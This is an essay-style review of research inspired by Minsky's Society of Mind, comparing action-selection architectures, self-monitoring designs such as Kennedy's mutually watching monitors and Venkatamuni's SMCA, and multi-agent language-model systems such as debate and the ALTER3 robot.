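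Maes added a second network of nine modules that monitored the first and adjusted its parameters. One module lowered the threshold if the first network took longer to choose an action than its surroundings took to change, and another lowered it during a deadlock. She started the first network with random parameters and ran the two together until the second stopped intervening, which happened fairly quickly every time. This is a weak test, since the second network's criteria determined when the first was doing well. Maes also set the second network's parameters by hand. She concluded that monitoring could itself be distributed, because both networks used the same algorithm. But this B-brain was an addition to a design that was meant to work through local links.

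Maes's modules also work poorly with many similar objects, because they can't take arguments. "Get the hammer" and "get the screwdriver" have to be separate modules, so a robot with ten actions and fifty tools might need 500. To solve this, Rhodes (1995), in *Pronomes in Behavior Nets*, borrowed Minsky's pronomes. A shared slot holds the tool that currently matters, and a single "get" module gets whatever is in the slot. The robot then needs one module for each action and one for each tool, or 60 in all.

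The longer chains this made possible exposed new faults. When an action failed, the network often repeated it indefinitely. When Rhodes made the network less persistent, it wavered between two plans without finishing either. A module for pounding nails could also hold on to the tool slot when no hammer was available, which blocked every other module that needed a tool. Rhodes traced the first two faults to the network having no record of which modules had run and whether they had succeeded. Rhodes was testing a remedy for the repeated failures and the blocked slot.

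### An animal with too much to do

Toby Tyrrell, then a doctoral student at the University of Edinburgh, tested several designs on a much harder problem. His simulated animal needs water and three kinds of food. It has to avoid two kinds of predator, stay away from cliffs and herds, groom itself, and get back to its den before dark, when it can't see. It often misperceives anything that isn't right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates before it dies, so it has to stay alive without hiding all the time.

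Tyrrell ran each design about 1,650 times from random starting conditions. He then repeated the tests in three other worlds, with altered perception, navigation or movement, in case a design had done well only because it suited the way he had modelled one of these. He spent about the same time tuning each design and corrected small faults but not fundamental ones. Even so, he regarded differences in score as fairly weak evidence.

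His best design extended one by the roboticists Kenneth Rosenblatt and David Payton. It is a hierarchy in which no upper level makes a choice. Every node stays active and passes positive or negative preferences to the nodes below, and the animal performs the action with the highest total. Suppose there is water to the north and to the east, and a cat to the north. The node for drinking gives both directions a positive preference, the node for escape gives north a strongly negative one, and the animal goes east. This is a compromise, but it avoids the fault Minsky found in averaging, because the animal carries out one complete action that serves both needs instead of heading for a point between two places.

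Bryson reports in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network scored lower than an animal programmed only to pursue, court and mate, which scored slightly over 2. Tyrrell's own design scored 8.09 in the same world.

Some of the reasons lie in the formula. Maes's network treats each fact about the surroundings as simply true or false, so a glimpse of something that might be a cat counts as much as a cat one step away. Dividing by *N* and *M* also distorts the animal's priorities. If there are ten ways to get food and only one way to get water, each food module receives a tenth of the energy from its goal, while the water module receives all the energy from its own. An animal that is equally hungry and thirsty will then tend to drink. Energy can also flow forward from a preparatory module and back again, so walking towards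 distant food may gain more activation than eating food that is already within reach.

Klaus Dorer, a cognitive scientist at the University of Freiburg, showed in *Behavior Networks for Continuous Domains using Situation-Dependent Motivations* that a flat network could do better. Dorer removed the division, kept separate totals for the energy from each goal, and counted only the strongest path from a goal to a module. These changes stopped energy from building up in loops, and Dorer proved that the activation levels always settle if the situation stays the same. In 30 games of simulated football between teams of two, the revised network averaged 7.8 goals, compared with 6.3 for Maes's original. The revised network also switched between behaviours half as often.

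The margin grew to 10.9 goals against 4.2 after two more changes, which let conditions be partly true and let a goal's importance depend on the situation, so that scoring mattered more in the opponent's half. The network had only eight modules and three goals, far fewer than Tyrrell's animal would require, and nobody has shown that the repairs would be enough there. Still, the results suggest that much of the trouble came from one formula rather than from flat networks themselves.

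### Choosing early or late

Joanna Bryson thought that designers such as Maes and Tyrrell had been wrong to keep every part of an animal's mind active all the time. Her architecture, Edmund, has modules that handle perception and action, but a separate selector decides when each one acts. The selector goes through a list of drives in order of priority, skips any that ran very recently, and picks the first one that the situation triggers. It then follows a short plan for that drive. After each basic action it starts again from the top of the list, so an urgent drive can interrupt.

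For example, fleeing is near the top of the list. When the animal detects a predator, it freezes if it can see the predator and is under cover, runs if it can see the predator but has no cover, and otherwise looks around. Meanwhile, the selector ignores food and mates, whereas Tyrrell's animal would keep weighing them up.

Bryson started with the mating plan and added other drives one by one until the animal scored about 65% as well as Tyrrell's. She then watched individual runs and found mistakes. Cats often killed the animal while it was frozen, so she stopped it from freezing when a cat was near. It sometimes explored so far that it couldn't find its den at nightfall, so she had it head home whenever it began to lose its bearings. Finally, she tried random values for six thresholds over 4,400 runs and retested the best values, which raised the average score by 25%.

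In *Reuse and arbitration in diverse Societies of Mind*, Ciarán O'Leary used the same worlds to test a cruder arrangement. Its five agents, called lookout, mater, maintenance, hunter and navigator, are much larger than Minsky's. Each proposes actions and specifies how long they can wait. The animal checks the agents in a fixed order and takes the first urgent proposal. If none is urgent, it considers those that can wait a little longer.

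| Design | Standard world | Altered perception | Worse navigation | Altered movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson's selector | 9.12 | 4.02 | 9.67 | 11.23 |
| Tyrrell's hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 |
| O'Leary's five agents | 6.86 | 3.54 | 6.35 | 8.30 |
| Simple drives (Tyrrell) | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 |

Small differences in score mean little, since Tyrrell's simple-drives program scored 7.11 in the standard world when O'Leary reran it, instead of 6.44. Bryson's design beat Tyrrell's by more than that 0.67 gap in two of the worlds, but Tyrrell's clearly won in the fourth. When Bryson made food scarcer, her animal scored 8.17 in the standard world and Tyrrell's scored 4.77, but Tyrrell's still won in the world with altered movement, by 12.53 to 10.74.

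Bryson's program, Edmund, was also much simpler than Tyrrell's. It had 26 thresholds, while Tyrrell's had 264 weights, although 189 of those were just 1 or −1. For Bryson, this simplicity was the main point, because finding a good design is the hardest part of building an intelligent system, and a designer who can ignore most of the possible interactions is more likely to find one.

The comparison favoured Bryson in some ways. She acknowledged that she had a published score to beat, and she tuned her animal on thousands of runs, while Tyrrell's used settings from 1993 that he had never adjusted for scarce food. Her results show that a small central selector can succeed in a dangerous and changing world, which many advocates of parallel control had doubted. They don't show that local control fails, because Tyrrell's design also ends with one comparison of all the actions. Bryson's animal picks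 a drive first and ignores most of the rest, while Tyrrell's considers every need until that final comparison.

Experience outside the simulation suggests a similar conclusion. In *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture*, Bryson looked for features that designers from several traditions had adopted after long use in real systems. She found that these designers tended to combine separate modules with a hierarchy for choosing between them and a parallel process that watches the surroundings for anything urgent.

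### When choosing becomes a problem of its own

Blackboard systems began with almost no control. Programs called knowledge sources share a memory, the blackboard. Each reads what the others have written and adds to it when it can. In Hearsay-II, a speech-understanding program built at Carnegie Mellon in the 1970s, one source might propose a syllable, another a word that contains it, and another a phrase that contains the word. The sources don't call one another directly, so a programmer can add a new one without rewriting the rest.

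One new blackboard entry can make many knowledge sources ready to run. If the system runs them all, it spends most of its computation on unlikely words, and the entries they add make still more sources ready. Hearsay-II therefore had a scheduler that rated the waiting sources and ran the most promising one. A good rating depends on how much of the sentence the system has recognized, because the sources that help when no word is certain differ from those that help when only the last word is missing.

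In 1985 Barbara Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at Stanford University, treated the choice of what to do next as a problem for knowledge sources to solve. Her architecture has a second blackboard, where control sources write policies such as "extend the longest phrase first". A simple scheduler then rates the waiting sources, including the control sources, according to the current policies. The system can change its strategy as it works, and moving the knowledge about control into separate sources made the central procedure simpler. However, the system still depends on a fixed central loop that lists the sources that are ready, picks one and runs it.

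Singh drew a different lesson from blackboards. Nobody had built one with hundreds of knowledge sources, let alone the thousands or millions of agents that Minsky imagined. In a system that large, most agents couldn't understand what the others had written, and those that could would often conflict. Singh thought such a system would need more managerial knowledge about which sources suit which problems. Hayes-Roth's second blackboard has a place for this knowledge, but somebody still has to write it or find a way for the system to learn it.

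### Building the theory itself

None of these programs used more than a few of Minsky's mechanisms. In his doctoral proposal, *A K-Line-Based Language for Artificial Intelligence Programming*, Robert Hearn (2002) wrote that his master's project was, as far as he knew, the first attempt to take many of the book's ideas about architecture at face value and build them. He had coded the project's simulated creature by hand, and described its behaviour as fairly rudimentary. For his doctorate, he planned to test his K-line language on creatures that walk, handle objects and communicate in a two-dimensional world.

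Hearn's agents coordinate by changing each other's states instead of sending messages. If one agent needs another to pick up an apple, it first uses a K-line to put the visual agency into the state that seeing an apple would produce. It then switches on the grasping agent. Because the visual agency is now predisposed to notice apples, the grasping agent doesn't need a message specifying what to grasp.

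Sharing agencies in this way creates a conflict. If another agent puts the visual agency into the apple state while it is following a glass of water, the creature may lose track of the glass. A manager could make agents take turns. Hearn avoided needing one by giving each agency a separate copy for every role. One copy holds the target and another the destination, while the original keeps following the glass. With five roles, an agency of 1,000 units needs 5,000 more, plus the circuits that connect them. The copies prevent agents from overwriting one another's memories, but they don't determine which agent moves the hand. The proposal includes no results to show how well the scheme works.

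Other researchers took single ideas from the book. Kenneth Haase wrote Framer, a language for managing large collections of frames. Michael Travers built LiveWorld, a programming environment for simulating groups of animals such as ant colonies. Erik Mueller wrote ThoughtTreasure, a program for understanding children's stories. Singh noted in 2003 that nobody had built a literal version of K-lines that combined a network of simple units with the methods of case-based reasoning. His own EM-ONE, from 2005, concentrated on critics.

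Few people tried to build Minsky's theory, so this record doesn't show that it failed. Singh blamed the lack of attempts partly on the division of AI into dozens of subfields, few of whose members thought about whole minds. The successes of Brooks and Maes don't count as successes for the theory either. Brooks's layers have no K-lines or mental managers, and Maes's modules consult explicit lists of preconditions and effects, which Minsky's agents are too simple to do. At most, these programs support the general idea of building behaviour from small specialised parts. In nearly every case, the builder either fixed the priorities by hand or ended up with a step that compares all the options, which should worry advocates of purely local control.

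### A fairer test

Settling the question would require an experiment that keeps the parts the same and changes only how they get to act. The 20 basic actions and 22 senses in Bryson's program would be a reasonable starting set. One version could use only inhibition between neighbours, with no shared threshold and no final comparison. Others could use Tyrrell's flowing preferences, Bryson's list of drives, or a Soar-like procedure that considers all the relevant knowledge before each action. Each version would need the same computing power, the same number of tuning runs and similarly skilled designers, and should be scored in worlds not used for tuning any of them.

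The experimenters should also repeat the test with hundreds and then thousands of modules, and disable some of them during the runs. One procedure can easily compare 20 actions, so a small test provides little evidence for or against Minsky's claim that no single place in a large mind could follow everything that happens there. If the local version kept its score while the central ones slowed down or became impossible to tune, Minsky's distrust of a single controller would have the experimental support it has so far lacked. The case for doing without a central selector would be very weak if a simple one still scored best with thousands of modules.

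## What does self-monitoring require of a society of agents?

The networks of Maes and Rhodes got stuck in ways that their modules couldn't detect. Minsky proposed a B-brain to deal with such problems. But a B-brain is also made of agents, so it needs something to observe and a way to tell good work from bad. Its monitoring takes time that the other agents could have used, and it can break down too.

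### Two levels

*Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990), a paper on how people judge their own memories, divides a mental process into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object-level. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the flow down. Nelson and Narens compare the two flows to those through a telephone handset. Speaking into the handset tells you nothing about the person at the other end, and similarly, a system that can interrupt its own work still needs a separate way to find out how the work is going.

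The object-level has no model of the meta-level, so Builder doesn't need to represent whatever monitors it. But the meta-level needs a model of Builder. Nelson and Narens cite a 1970 demonstration by Conant and Ashby that a system can steer a process from its present state to a goal only if it has a model of that process. This limits what a B-brain can do without understanding the A-brain. It can detect a loop with only a very crude model of normal activity, but it needs a model that includes towers to guide Builder to a taller one.

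A system can also follow its model perfectly and still fail. A student learning a list of words decides how well she needs to know them, judges how well she knows each one, and stops studying a word when her judgement reaches the target. Nelson and Leonesio told students to study each item until they were sure they would remember it, but the students later recalled only 49% of the items. Nelson and Narens suspected that people often judge a word just after studying it, when it is still in short-term memory, although the test will depend on long-term memory. Their preliminary results suggested that people predict better if they wait a little before judging. A monitor in a machine can fail in the same way if it tracks a process that is easy to observe instead of the one that performance depends on.

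### What a monitor can observe

Minsky's agents share no language, so an agent such as Grasp can't describe its activity to a monitor. The monitor can record which agents became active and in what order. A K-line stores part of this record, the set of agents active at one moment, but a monitor also needs the sequence and the outcome, as did EM-ONE's reflective critics.

A monitor can detect and respond to faults even if it can interpret little of the record it receives. *Distributed Meta-Management for Self-Protection and Self-Explanation* (Kennedy, 2008) describes a simulated vehicle that collects treasure, avoids ditches and recharges its batteries. If-then rules control the vehicle, and a monitor receives a list of the rules that fired recently. During a safe training period, the monitor learns which patterns of firing normally accompany each activity. Later, it infers a fault if the pattern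 is unfamiliar and the vehicle's situation has unexpectedly worsened. It then replaces the suspect rules with a trusted backup.

Requiring both signs makes sense because an unfamiliar pattern may only mean that the vehicle is somewhere new, and a loss of treasure may only be bad luck. The monitor doesn't need to know what any rule is for, but the type of record limits which faults it can explain. As Kennedy points out, a list of fired rules helps explain why the vehicle chose an action, while successive snapshots of its short-term memory would show how its beliefs and goals changed.

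### When monitoring repays its time

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out in 1991 how a system could decide whether to think further or act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out their rule. For each computation the system could perform, it estimates

*value of computation* = *expected value of the best action after thinking* − *expected value of the best action now* − *cost of thinking*.

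The system performs the computation with the highest value. If none has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

Suppose a robot is choosing a brick for the top of a tower. A tall brick earns 10 points if it stays up and nothing if it falls, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it will stay up. A flat brick will certainly stay up and earns 5 points. If the robot acts immediately, it should pick the tall brick, which earns 6 points on average.

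The robot could first simulate placing the tall brick. If the simulation is always right, the robot will use the tall brick 60% of the time and earn 10 points, and switch to the flat brick 40% of the time and earn 5. That averages 8 points, 2 more than placing the tall brick without simulating. If the simulation takes time worth 1 point, its net value is 1, and the robot should run it. If it takes time worth 3 points, its net value is −1, and the robot should just place the tall brick.

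Whether the robot should think before acting also depends on its confidence, because thinking helps only if it might change what the robot does. If the tall brick has a 95% chance of staying up, placing it immediately earns 9.5 points on average and simulating first earns 9.75. The gain of 0.25 points is too small to justify even the less demanding simulation.

This calculation puts bricks and time on one scale, which a society of agents lacks unless someone provides it. Cross-exclusion compares how strongly Builder and Wrecker are active, but a stronger signal from Builder than from Eat doesn't show that building a taller tower is worth more than eating. A monitor that has to choose between procedures with different goals needs a common measure of value.

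Checking can also affect what it checks. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (2026) likewise weighs the benefits of checking against its drawbacks, for programs that operate a computer through its screen. Reasoning, collecting evidence and verifying results all cause delays, and the program may have to act on the screen to get an observation. Similarly, a robot that tests a tower by pushing it may knock it over.

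Estimating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so the system could also estimate whether that is worth doing. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that if the basic reasoner is good, perfect reasoning about its reasoning will probably do worse than none, because it reaches the same solution but takes more computation. A moderate amount of reasoning about reasoning can be better than either extreme.

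Practical systems therefore settle for rough estimates. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) considers only the benefit of one more step of thinking, whereas the full definition in *Learning to select computations* (2017) covers the best sequence of further steps. Looking one step ahead takes less computation, but it can make the system stop thinking too soon. If the robot has to both weigh and measure the tall brick before it can predict anything, neither step has a benefit alone, so the robot will never start, even if the two steps together would have been worth doing. The system also has to rely at some point on a rule that it doesn't examine.

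### Monitors that can't see their own faults

A top-level rule that no agent examines may be wrong or become damaged. *A Society of Mind Approach to Cognition and Metacognition* (Venkatamuni, 2008) discusses this problem, which Kennedy calls "reflective blindness". If a fault deletes the part of a B-brain that detects loops, the B-brain can't detect the loss by looking for loops. Minsky suggested that a C-brain could watch the B-brain, but then the C-brain needs a monitor too, and so on without end.

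Kennedy's remedy is to have two monitors watch each other as well as the part that does the work. The chain of monitors then closes into a ring. Each monitor has to learn what the other looks like when it is working properly, which is difficult in a safe world because a monitor with no faults to repair does very little. Kennedy therefore trained them in stages:

1. Both monitors learn the vehicle's normal patterns in a world without attacks.
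2. Attacks damage only the vehicle's working rules. The monitors take turns repairing them, and each learns the pattern of the other's repairs.
3. Attacks can damage anything, including the monitors.

*Autonomous Recovery from Hostile Code Insertion using Distributed Reflection* (Kennedy and Sloman, 2003) reports that a system could recover from certain attacks even when some of its self-monitoring components were disabled.

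The monitors have to run at the same time. If they took turns, a broken monitor could fail to hand over control. They also need different models of the work, because a second monitor with the same knowledge and methods has no basis for correcting the first. If neither has any concept of balance, neither will detect that a tower is about to fall.

However, monitors with different models can reach different conclusions about what went wrong. Kennedy's simplest solution is for the first monitor that decides on a repair to inhibit the others, much like cross-exclusion. This is risky if hostile code has taken over the fastest monitor, so she also built a version with three monitors that vote by majority. It worked in her small simulated world, but training was more complicated because each monitor had to learn the voting procedure as part of the others' normal behaviour.

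When two components monitor each other, Nelson and Narens would not call either one a meta-level. They compare this symmetrical relation to two department heads discussing their departments, with neither above the other. For Kennedy, "meta-level" describes a role, so the same component can monitor in one relation and be monitored in another. The disagreement is partly about words, but it matters in practice because neither monitor has final control when each can change the other. Minsky had warned that two parts watching each other too closely might become unstable.

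A ring is still a better defence than a single monitor at the top, provided its members fail in different ways. It can't catch a mistake they all share, and Kennedy accepted that some gaps would remain in practice. It also uses more computing time and does more harm to the original task through mistaken repairs.

### Six layers in the fungus world

Vijayakumar Maragal Venkatamuni, a doctoral student at the University of Hull, added a metacognitive layer to a society of agents and measured the effect. His Society of Mind Cognitive Architecture (SMCA) controls simulated creatures in a "fungus world". The setting comes from Masanao Toda, who in the 1960s imagined robot miners that have to eat fungus to keep going on a distant planet.

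Venkatamuni's creatures collect ore, golden ore and crystals. Ordinary fungus gives them 10 units of energy. Medicine lowers their metabolism, which determines how quickly they use energy, and bad fungus raises it. SMCA has six layers:

| Layer | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | Follows fixed rules of movement | Moves ahead if the way is clear and turns left if it is blocked |
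| Reactive | Goes to the nearest item of one kind | Heads for the nearest ore |
| Deliberative | Uses a BDI model to choose between simpler behaviours | Stops collecting ore to look for food |
| Learning | Adjusts its estimate of how good each move is in each place | Raises the value of moves that bring it closer to ore |
| Metacontrol | Selects one of the trained BDI models and runs it | Selects the model for ore |
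| Metacognition | Compares the BDI models and switches between them | Switches from ore to crystals |

A BDI model is a decision procedure that chooses actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, a hungry creature might believe that there is fungus to the north, desire food, and form the intention to go north. BDI-Ore sends the creature to look for medicine if its metabolism is above the lowest level, for fungus if its energy is 40 or less, and otherwise for ore. BDI-Crystal replaces the fixed energy threshold with an estimate of how much energy the creature will need to reach food. All five BDI models are much more complex than one of Minsky's agents.

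Metacontrol can select a BDI model but can't work out reasons for changing it. If it selects BDI-Ore, the creature keeps looking for ore even when there are more crystals nearby. Only the metacognition layer can compare the models as the situation changes and switch to another. But the boundary between the two layers is not entirely clear, because Venkatamuni also says metacontrol decides "when to change between architecture possibilities".

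### How the top layer chooses

The metacognition layer's reasons are numbers. It first checks the creature's physical needs. The need for medicine is 0, 0.5 or 1, depending on whether metabolism is low, medium or high. The need for food is 0.75 if energy is below a threshold and 0 if it isn't. When both needs are 0, the layer compares the BDI models, using a norm and an affect for each:

*norm* = *items in view* / *items collected*

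*affect* = *norm* / (*items collected* + *age*)

Both formulas count only the items the model is meant to collect. If a creature hasn't collected any ore yet, the norm for BDI-Ore is 0.75.

Suppose a creature of age 10 has a low metabolism and plenty of energy. It has collected four pieces of ore and two crystals, and can see two more pieces of ore and three more crystals.

| BDI model | In view | Collected | Norm | Collected + age | Affect |
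|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ore | 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 14 | 0.036 |
| Crystal | 3 | 2 | 1.50 | 12 | 0.125 |
| Ore and crystal | 5 | 6 | 0.83 | 16 | 0.052 |

Venkatamuni gives two contradictory rules for the next step. In one passage, the layer chooses the goal with the highest affect and then the method with the highest affect, so this creature would go for crystals. Shortly afterwards, the layer compares the models by "the smallest affect value", which would send the same creature after ore. The first rule is more sensible because it favours whatever is plentiful and not yet collected, and because a high value also means an urgent need for food or medicine. But anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which rule produced the results.

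Affect is also a poor common measure of value. The thesis scores golden ore as five times as valuable as ordinary ore, but these formulas count the two equally and ignore how far away an item is. They also lower a model's affect as its collection grows, which penalizes success. Venkatamuni wrote that affect always lies between 0 and 1, but a creature of age 1 that has one crystal and sees five more has an affect of 5 / 2, or 2.5. He wrote three versions of each norm that count the items somewhat differently, and the program uses the largest result.

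### What the results show

Venkatamuni compared the metacognition agent with simpler ones over 25 cycles and averaged ten runs. The percentages below show the energy the creatures had left and the share of resources they collected.

| Rival agent | Rival's energy | Metacognition's energy | Rival's resources | Metacognition's resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive | 58% | 70% | 14% | 84% |
| Reactive (ore) | 52% | 70% | 64% | 82% |
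| BDI-Crystal | 68% | 70% | 49% | 84% |
| BDI3 (ore and crystal) | 65% | 70% | 70% | 84% |
| Metacontrol | 58% | 72% | 68% | 82% |

The metacognition agent won every comparison, and it beat metacontrol by 14 percentage points in both energy kept and resources collected. But metacontrol was a weak baseline, since BDI3, a single model with no layer to select it, kept more energy and collected slightly more resources. Adding a layer that could select models therefore didn't help by itself. Metacognition led BDI3 by only 5 points in energy, but still by 14 in resources.

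The energy results may have little to do with good judgement. Creatures start with 100 units and a medium metabolism, which uses 2 units per cycle, while a low metabolism uses 1. A creature that never ate but found medicine after 3 cycles would finish with 72 units, exactly the score for metacognition. One that found it after 17 cycles would finish with 58, exactly the score for metacontrol. The real creatures may well have eaten, but finding medicine sooner could account for the whole difference.

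A run of 25 cycles is also too short for eating and mining to conflict much. Without food or medicine, a creature with a medium metabolism would finish with 50 units, still above the level at which BDI-Ore looks for fungus. Venkatamuni ran a longer experiment, in which a BDI agent survived for 438 cycles and a simpler learning agent for 110, but it didn't include the metacognition agent.

Venkatamuni reported no significance tests, and ten runs are few for a world with randomly placed items, far fewer than Tyrrell used. In a separate test, creatures that could sense ten steps ahead kept 10% to 20% more energy than those that could sense five. He counts sensing range among the tools of metacognition, so a fair comparison has to give every agent the same range.

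He acknowledged that SMCA was limited to certain behaviours, supported little communication between agents, and would be difficult to test on real robots. His results are encouraging for a first attempt, but they don't show that reasoning about the BDI models caused the improvement.

SMCA also brings back a central controller. The lower layers handle each movement, but every switch from one BDI model to another depends on a single comparison at the top. This makes SMCA less centralised than Soar but more centralised than Minsky's many managers. The design leaves the top layer open to reflective blindness. If a programming error reversed the comparison of affects, the creature would pursue the wrong items, and no second monitor would catch the mistake. Venkatamuni described Kennedy's ring of monitors but didn't use one in SMCA.

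### Metacognition without a top layer

Newell's successors think a system can monitor itself without a separate monitor. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025), in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*, have the system think about its own thinking with the same cycle and memories it uses for everything else. Only the subject changes. Their proposal makes three additions to the Common Model:

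- Each module reports its condition to working memory, for example that it failed to retrieve something or has little confidence in the result.
- An episodic memory lets the system replay its earlier reasoning.
- Working memory can hold imagined situations next to the real one, with marks that prevent the system from confusing them.

The system still can't inspect its long-term memories. It can reason only about what they place in working memory. This restriction makes the system faster but leaves its self-knowledge incomplete.

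In one example, a system playing the word game Wordle retrieves "tripe" as a possible answer, along with a signal that the word is uncommon. It then searches its episodic memory for an earlier game with that answer. It finds none, but the search returns a signal that the word is very familiar. Since an uncommon word is unlikely to be familiar for any other reason, the system concludes that "tripe" was probably a previous answer and discards it, without a separate monitor examining the memory.

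In another example, a one-armed robot puts leftovers in a refrigerator, opening and closing the door for each item. When its instructor tells it to improve, the robot replays its actions and detects that it keeps closing the door only to reopen it. It then imagines having put one item away with more still to go, and learns not to close the door in that situation. Minsky would have called the result a suppressor.

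This design deals fairly well with the endless chain of monitors, because thinking about a thought requires no extra layer and stops when the reasoning no longer depends on information about the system itself. The reports and the episodic memory provide the traces. But thinking about thinking has to share the cycle with the task, and Laird and colleagues recognise that an urgent task may leave no time for it.

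The greater weakness is that the system has no independent check. If a false rule causes a mistake, the system may use the same rule when it reviews the mistake. The robot with the refrigerator door began its review only because a person complained. Laird and colleagues include other agents among the system's sources of information about itself, but an instructor is a separate monitor, even if it is outside the machine.

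Soar's subgoals and episodic memory already provide much of this machinery. ACT-R has no built-in equivalent of the subgoals. Laird and colleagues offer examples but no measurements, so it is still unclear whether their design monitors itself better than a layered one. *A Proposal for Extending the Common Model of Cognition to Emotion* (Rosenbloom, Laird and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested a more specialised monitor, a module for metacognitive assessment linked to one for emotion. The 2025 proposal needs no new modules, but treats that addition as compatible.

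### Language models and their own mistakes

Language models provide some evidence on whether a single system can judge its own work. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often miss an error in their own output but correct the same error when it seems to come from someone else. The average blind spot, which measures how much correction falls when the error is the model's own, was 64.5% across fourteen open-source models.

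When an error came from outside, the models also produced more words that often introduce a correction, with increases of 179.5% on one set of mathematics problems and 73.6% on another. Adding the word "Wait" after a model's own error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, while "But" and "However" had a smaller effect. The models therefore had the knowledge they needed but didn't apply it, much like Green in EM-ONE's table scene. *Self-Correction Bench* links the problem to training material with few examples of people correcting themselves.

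People have a related weakness. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition*, when people reason in a hurry, how easily an answer comes to them can create an illusion that it is right.

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) observes that several training methods improve self-correction, but that no earlier work formally explains why producing a word makes a model less able to detect an error in it. It also cites a study in which repeated self-refinement made the output worse, so more checking isn't always better.

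This blind spot differs from Kennedy's because no part of the model is missing or damaged. It therefore poses a problem for Newell's argument from shared context, since having all the knowledge in one place doesn't ensure that the system will use it. The result gives only partial support to separate monitors, because one added word removed most of the blind spot. However, that word came from outside the model, and adding it to every answer would waste time on answers that were already right. The fourteen models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have a smaller blind spot.

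### Separating the monitor from its side effects

The fungus world could support a much better test of self-monitoring. One creature would use BDI3 throughout, and another would switch between BDI models at random, as often as the metacognition agent does. The random version is needed to tell whether metacognition's reasons for switching help or whether any switching would help as much. Other creatures would use metacontrol, metacognition with the highest-affect rule, two monitors that watch each other, or a single Soar-like procedure that can reason about its own failures. All would need the same senses and total computing time, including time spent on monitoring. The runs should last hundreds of cycles, so that every creature has to eat, and the experimenters should report how much the scores vary.

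Halfway through some runs, the experimenters would damage the monitoring component, for example by reversing the comparison of affects. If the paired monitors recovered and the single top layer didn't, that would justify the extra complexity of Kennedy's design. If the Soar-like creature recovered just as often, a society of agents would have no special need for separate monitors. And if random switching matched metacognition even before the damage, the norms and affects would be adding nothing useful.

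## Do several language-model agents do better than one?

Language models can discuss their choices with one another, which the BDI models in Venkatamuni's fungus world couldn't do. Since 2023, researchers have built many groups of language models with Minsky's theory in mind. These groups differ from Minsky's society in that their members share a rich language and none of them is simple.

The shared language removes much of the difficulty Minsky's agents had in communicating. If one language-model agent writes "the second block from the bottom is loose", any other can use the sentence, and a programmer can replace either agent without changing the rest of the system. Ordinary language isn't always enough, though, because the program that runs the group often needs replies in a fixed format. *MASLab* (2025) found that when one such system ran on a fairly small model, badly formatted replies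 caused more than half of its errors on two of three tests.

Losing the simplicity of Minsky's agents matters more to his theory than to engineers, because a system built from models that are already capable doesn't show where intelligence comes from, however well it performs. But such a system does allow a comparison that the MIT group never ran on its robot. One language model can usually attempt the whole job alone, so researchers can test it against several models that divide the work.

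### The societies of 2023

In *Mindstorms in Natural Language-Based Societies of Mind*, Zhuge, Liu and colleagues (2023) built several groups of models that solved problems by interviewing one another in English. One group of five answered multiple-choice questions about pictures. A language model called the organizer read the question and wrote a smaller question, which three vision models answered. The organizer used their answers to write the next question. After a fixed number of rounds, it summarized the conversation, and another language model, the leader, chose the final answer.

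This group got 67.42% of the questions right, while the best single model in the comparison got 60.3%. The single model was a vision model without the two large language models, so the two systems differed in knowledge and computing power as well as organisation. Accuracy also rose as the number of vision models went from one to three, which is a better comparison, although each added model required more computation.

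Zhuge and colleagues called the arrangement with a leader a monarchy. They also tried a democracy, in which the members voted on one another's answers, and it did worse. They suspected that the vision models understood language too poorly to judge the answers, so the result is evidence only against letting weak judges vote.

Zhuge and colleagues' largest society had 129 members. It included 26 artists, each working in a different style, and 50 critics with different professions, who voted on the best description to give to an image generator. Zhuge and colleagues thought the resulting pictures tended to be more artistic, but this was only a preliminary judgement by eye. In another group, which designed three-dimensional objects, more than two rounds of discussion brought no significant improvement.

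In the same year, Yilun Du and colleagues introduced a form of debate in which language models answer a question, criticise one another's answers and revise their own. It improved results in mathematics and on factual questions. Giovannelli and Kent (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* that later researchers found most of the gain came from taking a majority vote. If three models are each right 60% of the time, independently, the majority is right 64.8% of the time without any discussion.

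The discussion itself behaved like a martingale, a process whose expected next value is its current value. If the models in many debates give the right answer a 60% chance, another round might move some to 80% and others to 40%, but the average would still be 60%. The models also tended to become more confident with each round, whether or not they had become more accurate.

Giovannelli and Kent, who cite Minsky as an inspiration, conclude that debate is more valuable for questions where any position might lose to a better argument, as in ethics. That may be true, but it is hard to show without an answer key. Their own system scores a position by multiplying the average strength of its claims by *n* / (*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of claims. One claim of strength 0.8 scores 0.4, while four such claims score 0.64. Opponents can attack weak claims, but a debater can still raise its score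 by adding claims of the same strength.

### A robot in Venice

Maruyama, Yoshida and colleagues (2025) consider the design in *A Concurrent Modular Agent* a practical realization of the Society of Mind. It used about 20 modules to control a humanoid robot called ALTER3, and many of these modules send their own instructions to a language model. One module summarizes the ten most recent memories. Another takes the camera image and describes a desired action in that scene. Three more, called Magi A, B and C, talk to one another so that the robot doesn't only react to visitors.

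The modules all run at once, with no central loop to schedule them. They coordinate through messages and a shared memory, much as knowledge sources use a blackboard. A monitoring layer above them resembles a B-brain. One of its modules reports on the state of the others, one rewrites their instructions in response to the report, and one continually revises the robot's autobiography. Several lower modules also use the report to determine whether they run.

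ALTER3 spent 14 hours talking to visitors at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. Maruyama and colleagues recorded when each module was active and published samples of the text. In one sample, Magi B suggests juggling flaming torches to keep people's attention, and the autobiography mentions it, so information passed between modules.

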